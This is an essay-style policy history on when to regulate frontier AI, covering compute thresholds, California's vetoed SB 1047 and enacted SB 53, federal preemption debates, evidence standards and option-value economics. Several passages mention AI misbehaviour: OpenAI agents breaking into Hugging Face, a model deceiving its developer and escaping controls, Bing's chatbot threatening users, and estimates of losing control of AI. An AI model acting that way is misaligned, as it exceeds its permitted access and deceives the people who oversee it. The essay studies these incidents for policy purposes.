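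Developers also learned to get the same ability from less computing. Epoch AI's researchers estimated that the computing needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate continued, an ability that took 10^25 operations when EU negotiators reached their deal in December 2023 would take about a twenty-third as many in December 2026. An early sign came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled OpenAI's best public reasoning model on many tests. DeepSeek's figures for the model R1 was built on (37 billion parameters active at a time and 14.8 trillion tokens) imply about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold.

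The EU partly prepared for this. The Commission can change the threshold and apply the stricter duties to a model below it. In California, a state agency must recommend updates to the legal definitions every year. Both arrangements follow Collingridge's advice, if officials use them.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, defend such thresholds by distinguishing substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it, for example by making them register a model or report an accident. If developers above the threshold only have to register, setting it too low creates a little unnecessary paperwork for some companies. They add that until governments can evaluate models well, there may be no better proxy. This is a good answer to the complaint that a threshold covers too many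 models, but it doesn't help with a dangerous model below the threshold, since its developer never has to register it.

### SB 1047 and the veto

In 2024, California tried to legislate early. SB 1047, written by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. When the legislature passed it that August, no public model clearly met both thresholds, so the bill was aimed at the next generation of models.

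Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, make sure it could shut down every copy under its control, and write a safety plan. It could not have released the model if there was an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from causes such as a biological weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure. From 2026 an outside auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year. The state's attorney general could have sued.

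OpenAI, Google, Meta and several members of Congress opposed the bill, while Anthropic judged that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Opponents argued that developers would stop publishing model weights because they might be liable for what other people did with them. They also said that the federal government should set safety rules for such models, and that it was too soon to act, as Yann LeCun had argued with his comparison to early jets. Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote in a letter, quoted by Casper and colleagues, that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models caused harm on the scale the bill addressed.

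Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it selected models by size and cost, though smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that it applied strict standards to large models even when people used them for harmless tasks. He wanted an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". He also wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", so he was objecting to the bill's design and did not claim that all regulation should wait.

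His point about small models anticipated DeepSeek by four months. But it was an odd reason for a veto, because a bill that misses some dangerous models is still better than no bill if it handles the others well. The objection that the bill would burden harmless uses was stronger. A developer can't know in advance everything customers will do with a general-purpose model. SB 1047 also left courts to decide what "reasonable care" meant in a field with few settled practices.

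### What California got a year later

Newsom appointed a group of experts, who published their final report in June 2025. They recommended that developers disclose more, report incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. Wiener wrote much of this into a new bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it exactly one year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (in force from 2026) |
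|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | Developers above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Write it, follow it and publish a redacted copy | The same |
| Release | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Allowed after publishing a report on the model |
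| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down copies it controls | No requirement |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None, though developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Protects employees and contractors | Protects mainly staff who work on safety |
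| Largest fine | 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30 per cent | $1 million per violation |

The year's wait produced a law that companies could accept. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and the rest of the industry opposed it much less than SB 1047. Its revenue test protects start-ups more reliably than a test based on training costs. SB 53 also deals more directly with models that companies use internally, by requiring the largest developers to regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from such use. This was a useful addition because laboratories increasingly use their best models for research before releasing them.

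In exchange, California gave up nearly everything that could have stopped a release. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published safety plans, but they can change those plans if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, and SB 53 did not prohibit this. Under SB 1047, developers would still have had a duty not to release an unreasonably dangerous model, regardless of their own policies.

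SB 53 also has narrower rules on reporting incidents than SB 1047 would have had. Under SB 53, a developer must report a loss of control over a model that causes death or bodily injury, but the Hugging Face break-in injured nobody. The developer must also report a model that deceives it and escapes its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. SB 1047 would have covered any incident that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm because a model acted without a user's request. It is debatable whether the warning signs in May 2026 met that test, but the state would have been more likely to hear about them under SB 1047.

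It is hard to show that the veto of SB 1047 has caused any harm so far. No documented incident has clearly reached the level of critical harm the bill was meant to prevent, and the leading companies were already publishing safety plans voluntarily. The measurable loss is one year of mandatory incident reports and the audits that would have begun in 2026.

In the twelve months after the governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, both Anthropic and OpenAI decided that they could no longer rule out that their newest models would help a novice make a biological weapon, and added safeguards. If a lack of evidence had been the main obstacle in 2024, California should then have passed a law at least as strong as SB 1047. It passed a weaker one, because the law could only be as strong as the industry and the governor would accept, and the new evidence doesn't seem to have changed that very much. This counts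 against deferrers' usual assumption that legislators will respond in proportion once a danger is clearer.

### Washington and the states

Congress has spent much of its time on AI considering whether to stop states from passing their own laws. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband money from states that kept laws he considered burdensome. New York still adopted the RAISE Act that month. Its final terms are close to those of SB 53, but it requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours.

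The case for a single national law is reasonable, since fifty sets of rules for one model would be wasteful. But blocking state laws before a national one exists postpones regulation everywhere until Congress agrees on one. Legislators have shortened the period they ask for. A draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in June 2026 would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

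In July, Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced part of that plan separately as the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the act's main requirements as independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with more duties for larger developers. The act would restore the audits that California dropped. But in mid-September, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) found that none of the eleven had reached a vote of the full House.

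Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted a stronger law. It would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophe and let the government block a release, subject to a challenge in court. The negotiators had not agreed how much power the government should have or who would run the safety tests. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by the end of September.

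In June, Anthropic asked Congress not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). In October, Politico published a bill that the company had been circulating privately. The bill would override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but would not need a licence, and the companies they evaluated could pay them. One lawyer predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Anthropic said its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

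The provision on blocking models matters most for timing. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that a model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. If tests suggested that a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the danger would be that one of millions of users would try it, perhaps in three years. A judge might well accept that this is foreseeable, but "imminent" usually means about to happen. By the time officials could prove the risk was imminent, somebody might already have the instructions or a copy of the weights.

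A strict test, applied by a court, helps protect companies from a government that might threaten to block a product to punish a company it dislikes. But the test could require strong evidence of a severe danger without requiring the danger to be imminent. As drafted, it would prevent the government from acting early, however strong the evidence.

Trump's statements gave companies and states little idea of which bill he might sign. On 14 September 2026 he called himself a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI and said efforts to limit the technology were part of a "SICK conspiracy" (Newsday, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails*, 2026). Fifteen days later he and the leaders of several AI companies signed an agreement on internal and external reviews (Scripps News, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). In early November he seemed open to guardrails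 (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026). Ten days later he warned other governments against robust regulation (Business Standard, *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*, 2026). At the end of November the United States still had no federal law on catastrophic risks from AI, so California's law was the main one in force.

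### How much evidence a law needs

The February 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evidence dilemma" between acting too early and waiting too long. The dilemma arises because AI's abilities change quickly, while evidence about their dangers and about which safeguards work arrives slowly. It closely resembles the Collingridge dilemma, except that Collingridge worried about a technology becoming hard to change, and the *Report* adds the concern that the rules could too. The *Report* leaves governments to decide what to do about it.

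In 2024 the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued that any "highly committal policy" should meet a high standard of evidence. They wanted researchers to study marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. If a library already contains everything a chatbot could tell someone planning a poisoning, restricting the chatbot does little to prevent it.

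Casper and colleagues replied that a high standard of evidence favours delay because the evidence is biased. Companies decide what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened its users in 2023, Microsoft fixed it without publishing what had gone wrong. Some harms are hard to measure, and there is no data on a disaster that has never happened. The space shuttle Challenger had flown successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986. Companies also have a reason not to look too closely, because lawyers advise them that an engineer's written warning may later help someone sue.

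Casper and colleagues therefore proposed fifteen goals for regulation, all of them process rules. Governments could set up institutes to study AI and require developers to register their models, assess the risks, let outsiders assess them too, describe their security and shutdown procedures, and report incidents. Courts could then compare a developer's records with those of its competitors to identify careless companies. By the authors' count in February 2025, the EU had met nine of the goals fully and five partly, while the United States had fully met only one, by having an institute. California's SB 53 has since met about half a dozen.

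By 2025 Bommasani and a slightly larger group had moved close to this position. They still wanted policy to rest on evidence, but said officials should not wait idly for it. They recommended that governments encourage testing before release, require companies to publish more about their safety practices, track harms after release and protect outside researchers from legal threats. They also favored if-then rules. The three leaders of Newsom's expert group were among the co-authors, which helps explain why SB 53 looks much like a list of ways to obtain evidence.

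The two groups agree on most of what governments should do first, but they differ over costly rules that limit what developers may do. Casper and colleagues concede that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone these rules, though not always a sufficient one. Bommasani's group would generally wait for evidence of marginal risk. On either view, Newsom's veto went too far, because SB 1047 combined costly limits with first steps that both groups support, and he rejected both. He could have told Wiener in 2024 that he would sign a bill with only the incident reporting and whistleblower protections.

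### What tobacco and fossil fuels show

Casper and colleagues back up their warning with history. They print three unsigned passages calling for more evidence and invite readers to guess the sources. One comes from a doctor who told Congress in 1965 that action on tobacco needed "reasonably positive evidence", one from a physicist who argued against climate action in 1990, and one from the Lofgren letter about SB 1047. The passages do sound alike. They also note that five authors of Bommasani's 2024 article had ties to AI companies that the original article did not disclose. (The group listed such ties in 2025.)

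But by 1965 the evidence that the doctor asked for already existed. Researchers had spent fifteen years comparing smokers with non-smokers, and the US Surgeon General had reported that men who smoked were nine to ten times as likely to die of lung cancer. In 2024, by contrast, nobody had observed an AI model causing mass casualties, so Lofgren's statement was accurate when she made it. The tobacco case shows that an industry may demand more evidence in bad faith, but not how to act when the evidence really is missing.

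Climate change in 1990 is a closer match to AI. Scientists had measured carbon dioxide in the air since 1958 and understood why it should warm the planet. But in its first report that year, the UN's climate panel did not expect anyone to detect the effect beyond doubt for another decade or more. Governments had to judge a forecast, as they do with AI. The climate forecast was much firmer, though, because it followed from well-established physics, and AI researchers have no comparable theory of how dangerous a model with a given amount of training will be.

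The ozone layer is a better precedent for acting early. In 1974 two chemists predicted that gases used in spray cans would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. The United States banned most such sprays in 1978, seven years before British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. In 1987 governments agreed on a treaty they could revise, and they tightened it several times as they learned more. They also had a specific mechanism to test and cheap substitutes for many uses. The case for SB 1047 had less of this support, because nobody could say how likely a critical harm was and frontier models have no substitute.

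Caution about a forecast can also prove unnecessary. After the 1975 meeting at Asilomar on genetic engineering, the US government imposed strict guidelines on the research it funded, then relaxed them within a few years as experiments showed little danger. Researchers lost some time, but the loss was small because officials could loosen guidelines without asking Congress to change a statute.

The tobacco precedent applies much better to ordinary harms from AI than to catastrophes. Researchers can test whether a hiring program rejects qualified women, and many have found such bias, just as epidemiologists could count cancers. Casper and colleagues quote an adviser who nevertheless called rules against AI discrimination "a solution in search of a problem". If the tobacco precedent is an argument against delay, it is a stronger argument against the EU's sixteen-month postponement of its rules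 on hiring and credit than against Newsom's veto of a bill about catastrophes. But the EU postponed its rules because the standards weren't ready, not because it denied the harm, and the tobacco case has no close parallel to that.

Tobacco and oil companies also had private research confirming the danger while they told the public it was uncertain. AI companies are similarly placed to learn of dangers first, even if they behave better. Anthropic removed from a public report most of the findings that METR considered most informative, and OpenAI's staff saw their agents misbehave weeks before anyone outside the company heard of it. Waiting for evidence makes sense only if the evidence reaches the people who are waiting, and companies won't reliably provide it unless a law requires them to.

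## What should trigger action

Evidence is worth waiting for only if it might change the decision and its benefit outweighs the harm from delay. Economists developed a method for making this comparison in the 1970s for environmental decisions, and it suits AI fairly well.

### The value of waiting to learn

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied irreversible decisions. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein retells Arrow and Fisher's example in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), where the authorities can either preserve a redwood forest or open it to loggers. If they preserve it now, they can still fell it later, but they cannot undo the felling. Arrow and Fisher argued that the expected benefits of felling should be "adjusted to reflect the loss of options it entails". Economists call this adjustment option value, or quasi-option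 value.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, gives a numerical example of a similar choice. Keeping a forest for now and then preserving it is worth 320 if it proves valuable, for instance because it contains useful genetic information, and 60 if it doesn't. Keeping it for now and then clearing it for farming is worth 140 either way. If the two possibilities are equally likely and clearing the forest at once is worth 200, an owner who had to choose today would clear it, because preserving it for good is worth only 190 on average. An owner who waits can preserve the forest if it proves valuable and clear it otherwise, which is worth 230 on average, so the option value is 30.

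All of that 30 comes from learning. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, stresses that being able to postpone a decision is valuable only because the decision-maker expects to learn in the meantime. People who say it is too early to act on AI should therefore be able to say what they expect to learn, roughly when, and what they would then do differently. Mustafa Suleyman called moral consideration for AI premature without naming any discovery that would change his mind, so option value does not support his position.

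### Irreversible harm and irreversible spending

In the forest example, only one of the choices is irreversible. But environmental policy usually involves two kinds of irreversibility, as the economist Robert Pindyck pointed out in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (1998). A power company can't recover the money it spends on equipment to clean its smoke, which is a reason to wait until the need is clearer. Greenhouse gases, however, stay in the atmosphere for a very long time, which is a reason to act before the need is clear.

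Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, worked through a case in which a government can stop a pollutant now, at a cost of $2 billion, or decide in ten years. Each ton does $20 of damage a year, but after ten years the figure will be either $10 or $30, with equal probability. Waiting is better by $87 million because there is an even chance that the government will never need to spend the money. This holds even though acting now would prevent $2.5 billion of damage and so pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. If the pollutant disappears at 1 per cent a year instead of 2, more of the damage is irreversible, and acting now is better by $162 million.

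More uncertainty made waiting more attractive in this example. When Pindyck changed the possible damage to $0 or $40, the average stayed the same but the advantage of waiting rose to $506 million. If the damage turns out to be high, the government can still adopt the policy and has lost only time. If the damage turns out to be zero, the government has avoided spending $2 billion on a policy it didn't need. So uncertainty alone is not an argument for precaution. But the example assumes that the policy will work as well in ten years as it would today, and that people will know the answer by then. Those who want an early start on AI safety dispute both assumptions.

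On climate policy, *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) says that waiting can be best when people learn fast and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and a risk of sudden tipping points favour early action. AI seems closer to the second case because its abilities change faster than researchers can finish studying them.

With AI, too, both failing to restrict and restricting can do irreversible harm. A developer can withdraw a model it offers through its own website, but it cannot recall weights it has published. A restriction that delays a life-saving drug causes deaths that repealing the restriction later cannot undo. Sunstein warns that every option may involve irreversible losses, as when a country cuts its emissions by building nuclear power stations. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum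 post, adds that reversibility is a matter of degree and that delay can itself eliminate an option if the opportunity passes.

### Whether people learn by waiting or by using AI

Economists have applied this reasoning to AI and reached different conclusions about delay. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) modelled a technology that may turn out to be disastrous and that some industries cannot abandon once they adopt it. They assumed that people learn about the danger over time, regardless of how widely the technology is used. In their model, the best plan is to adopt it slowly and speed up once disaster looks unlikely, even for a planner who is not averse to risk. They also assumed that the damage grows with the technology's abilities, so faster improvement is generally a reason for slower adoption.

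Gans (2024) replied in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that some harms come to light only when people use AI. To illustrate, suppose that using AI for one period gains 1 if it is harmless and loses 3 if it is harmful, and that the chance of harm is 35 per cent. The first period then loses 0.4 on average. But people then know whether AI is harmful, and if it is harmless they gain another 1 in the second period, worth 0.9 today. The 65 per cent chance of that gain adds about 0.59, so the trial is worth making. If people cannot withdraw the technology, however, harmful AI causes losses in the second period as well, and the trial loses about 0.76 overall.

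The worst incidents of 2026 happened during training and testing, which suggests that developers can learn a good deal before general release. But the incidents were so informative because the agents reached real systems, which supports Gans. The sensible course is to learn from use that is small enough to reverse. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how companies should adopt AI, recommends something similar. A company can learn about its own needs from a small pilot while leaving the large decision open, though the pilot is worth paying for only if it improves that decision.

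### The lead-time rule

Option value gives reasons for and against waiting, but people also need to know how long they can afford to wait. That depends on lead time. Work on a safeguard should start when

earliest plausible arrival ≤ time to build the safeguard + time to notice and decide

with the arrival measured in years from now. "Earliest plausible" needs a number, and a reasonable choice is the year by which informed people give the capability a 10 per cent chance. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, that year was 2027 for machines that outperform people at every task, while the even-chance year was 2047. A safeguard that took six years to build was already late by the first date and could wait until about 2041 by the second. The rule resembles Robin Hanson's for field building, except that it starts from the earliest date worth preparing for instead of the expected one.

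People tend to forget that it takes time to notice a problem and decide what to do about it. At OpenAI, about ten weeks passed between the first warning sign and the company's discovery that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. California took another year to pass a safety law after its governor vetoed the first bill.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) estimated the lead time that safety research would need in a scenario based on the AI Futures Project's judgments. The scenario begins when AI can do all software engineering and ends when AI beats top human experts at nearly everything, which takes 18 months at full speed. A regulator wants to keep the chance of losing control of AI to roughly 1 per cent a month. Without protection, the last model would be 57 times as dangerous as this limit allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost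 six times. That would take about 17 months if a company put all its computing power into safety research.

That leaves almost no time to develop the models. If the regulator allowed each milestone to slip by up to a year, the company would have 30 months. Even then, no plan could meet both the limit on danger and the limit on delay if safety research were less than 57 per cent as productive as assumed. Gan emphasises that nobody has measured that productivity, so the months are illustrative. But the scenario shows why last-minute work may fail even when money and computing power are plentiful. Gan accepts that later research may be more productive and that its results have less time to become outdated. But a late pause does nothing about the risks people have already faced.

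A clear warning would help, but early work would still be necessary. Cook and Corlouer added a "fire alarm" to their model of safety spending. Once it goes off, funders know when AGI will arrive and can spend their savings on last-minute work. Six months' warning improved the chance of success by 36 per cent, and a year's warning improved it by 56 per cent. Adding the alarm also raised the best rate of spending before it went off, which they had not particularly expected.

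### An illustration of the break-even point

A safeguard may be due under the lead-time rule even when useful work on it is impossible. The example below uses hypothetical numbers to compare the risk of acting too late with the risk of misdirecting the work.

It extends the calculation at the beginning of this history, in which a unit of work is worth *n* if done now. If the work is delayed, it is worth 1 if the capability arrives late and nothing if it arrives early. With a 20 per cent chance of early arrival, waiting is worth 0.8 on average, so working now is better only if *n* exceeds 0.8.

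This assumes that work done now is equally useful whenever the capability comes. On Cotton-Barratt's argument it counts for more if the capability comes early, because so little other work will exist. If it counts ten times as much, doing it now is worth

n × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10) = 2.8n

Waiting is still worth 0.8, so the break-even value of *n* falls to 0.8/2.8, or about 0.29. Other assumptions give the following break-even values.

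| Chance of early arrival | Early work counts the same | Counts twice as much | Counts ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.09 |

If early research keeps only a tenth of its value, the upper end of Toby Ord's 2014 guess for specific research, waiting is better until the chance of early arrival is close to 50 per cent, even if early arrival makes the work ten times as important. That factor of ten is probably too high for subjects that funders have since discovered. Research that keeps half its value is worth starting at a 20 per cent chance of early arrival if hardly anyone else is doing it, but not if early arrival only doubles its importance.

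### Four kinds of action

Suppose that in December 2026 people judge that a dangerous capability could plausibly arrive as early as the start of 2036, and that they need six months to notice and decide. The building times in this table are rough. The time for restrictions is based on the EU's AI Act, whose rules on hiring software will have taken more than six and a half years to go from proposal to enforcement, if the new date holds.

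| Action | Time to build | Latest start | What else affects the timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field building | 15 years | Mid-2020 | Trained people are useful whatever form AI takes |
| Binding restrictions | 6½ years | Start of 2029 | Mistakes bind everyone and may be hard to undo |
| Design-specific research | 2 years | Mid-2033 | It may be worth little until the design is known |
| Monitoring and disclosure | 1 year | Mid-2034 | The results show whether 2036 is still the right date |

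For a single capability, the latest dates by which different actions must start are fourteen years apart, so "too early" can be true of one action and badly wrong about another.

Monitoring and disclosure should start first, although the table lists them last. The other starting dates all depend on 2036 being about right, and without monitoring, people won't find out if it should now be 2030. Anyone who wants to defer the other three actions to learn more has a particularly strong reason to support this one, which costs little and is easy to stop. It can still be useless if the results don't reach the right people, as happened at OpenAI, so a disclosure law should specify who must read the reports and what they can do about them.

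Field building has the longest lead time, and relying on the median forecast is especially misleading when planning it. The survey Ord cited in 2014 had a median date of 2040. Someone who relied on that date and thought a field took fifteen years to mature would have begun recruiting in 2025, when AI companies were already adding safeguards against biological weapons. Recruiting too early wastes some careers, but people can usually move to other work on AI, so the loss is only partly irreversible.

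The trigger for design-specific research should be an event, because *n* can rise sharply once a design starts to outperform its rivals. Research on controlling language models has a high *n* today because the models exist and companies depend on them, but a method for controlling an unknown successor may still have a very low *n*. If a result would not remain useful when the next generation of systems learned in a different way, funders should wait until they have good evidence about which design will win. MIRI already had such evidence when it chose its 2017 programme.

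Binding restrictions are the hardest case, because both the harm they prevent and the losses they cause may be irreversible. Legislators can pass a law early, commission the technical standards and have inspectors trained, but delay the expensive duties until AI systems reach a capability threshold, as some companies' policies already do. Most of the lead time then passes before anyone bears the main expense. An expiry date or a scheduled review makes mistakes easier to correct. The political difficulty remains, since the companies concerned can lobby for a postponement as the threshold approaches.

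Legislators can also start by restricting actions that nobody can undo. Acemoglu and Lensman found that where a regulator can't set a separate tax for each industry, it may help to ban a new technology in only the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen. For AI, that could mean restricting the publication of weights for models that might guide a novice through making a biological weapon, while allowing companies to offer the same models under supervision. People would keep most of the benefits and continue to learn from use, as Gans recommends.

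### Guesswork and small probabilities

Lead times are guesses, and anyone who wants to start now can make every safeguard overdue by choosing a long one. The best protection is to base the estimate on how long similar projects took. Plans are a poor guide; the European standards bodies missed two deadlines for the AI Act. Starting a small part of the work also gives a better estimate of how long the rest will take. The argument for deferral depends on the same guess, because it assumes there will be enough time later. Stating the estimate at least lets other people check it.

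The other objection is that an early arrival is always possible, so the mere possibility could justify anything. The break-even table partly meets this objection, because a small chance of early arrival justifies early work only if that work keeps most of its value. When the chance is 1 per cent, early work has to keep 91 per cent of its value to match later work, even if it would count ten times as much should the danger arrive early. With a factor of 30, the highest of the estimates Cotton-Barratt collected for how much more work a late problem would receive, it must still keep 77 per cent. Assuming a larger catastrophe doesn't strengthen the case for early work, because a disaster is about as bad in 2050 as in 2030, so its size affects early and late work equally. People still have to decide how much effort the danger deserves compared with other problems, since this comparison only covers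 when to work on it.

The size of the catastrophe does not cancel out when the action is a restriction, because restrictions impose large burdens on people now. Sunstein argues that keeping an option open is worth some sacrifice, and that how much depends on the likelihood and size of the losses on all sides. Irreversibility alone does not justify a special policy, since even losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible.

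The cost of restrictions can also fall as people learn more. In Gan's scenario, a plan designed for the least productive safety research it could tolerate cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 8 per cent, but customers lost 13 per cent of the value of five years of AI services. If a regulator knew that the research was as productive as assumed, a similar plan could reduce that loss to as little as 4.1 per cent. Measuring how well safety research works would therefore lower the cost of later restrictions, and the measuring can start long before anyone agrees to them.

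The 10 per cent used to define the earliest plausible date should also depend on how drastic the action is. A 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe within the lead time may be enough to justify drafting a law or paying a monitoring team, but it is a much weaker reason for withdrawing a technology that many people depend on.
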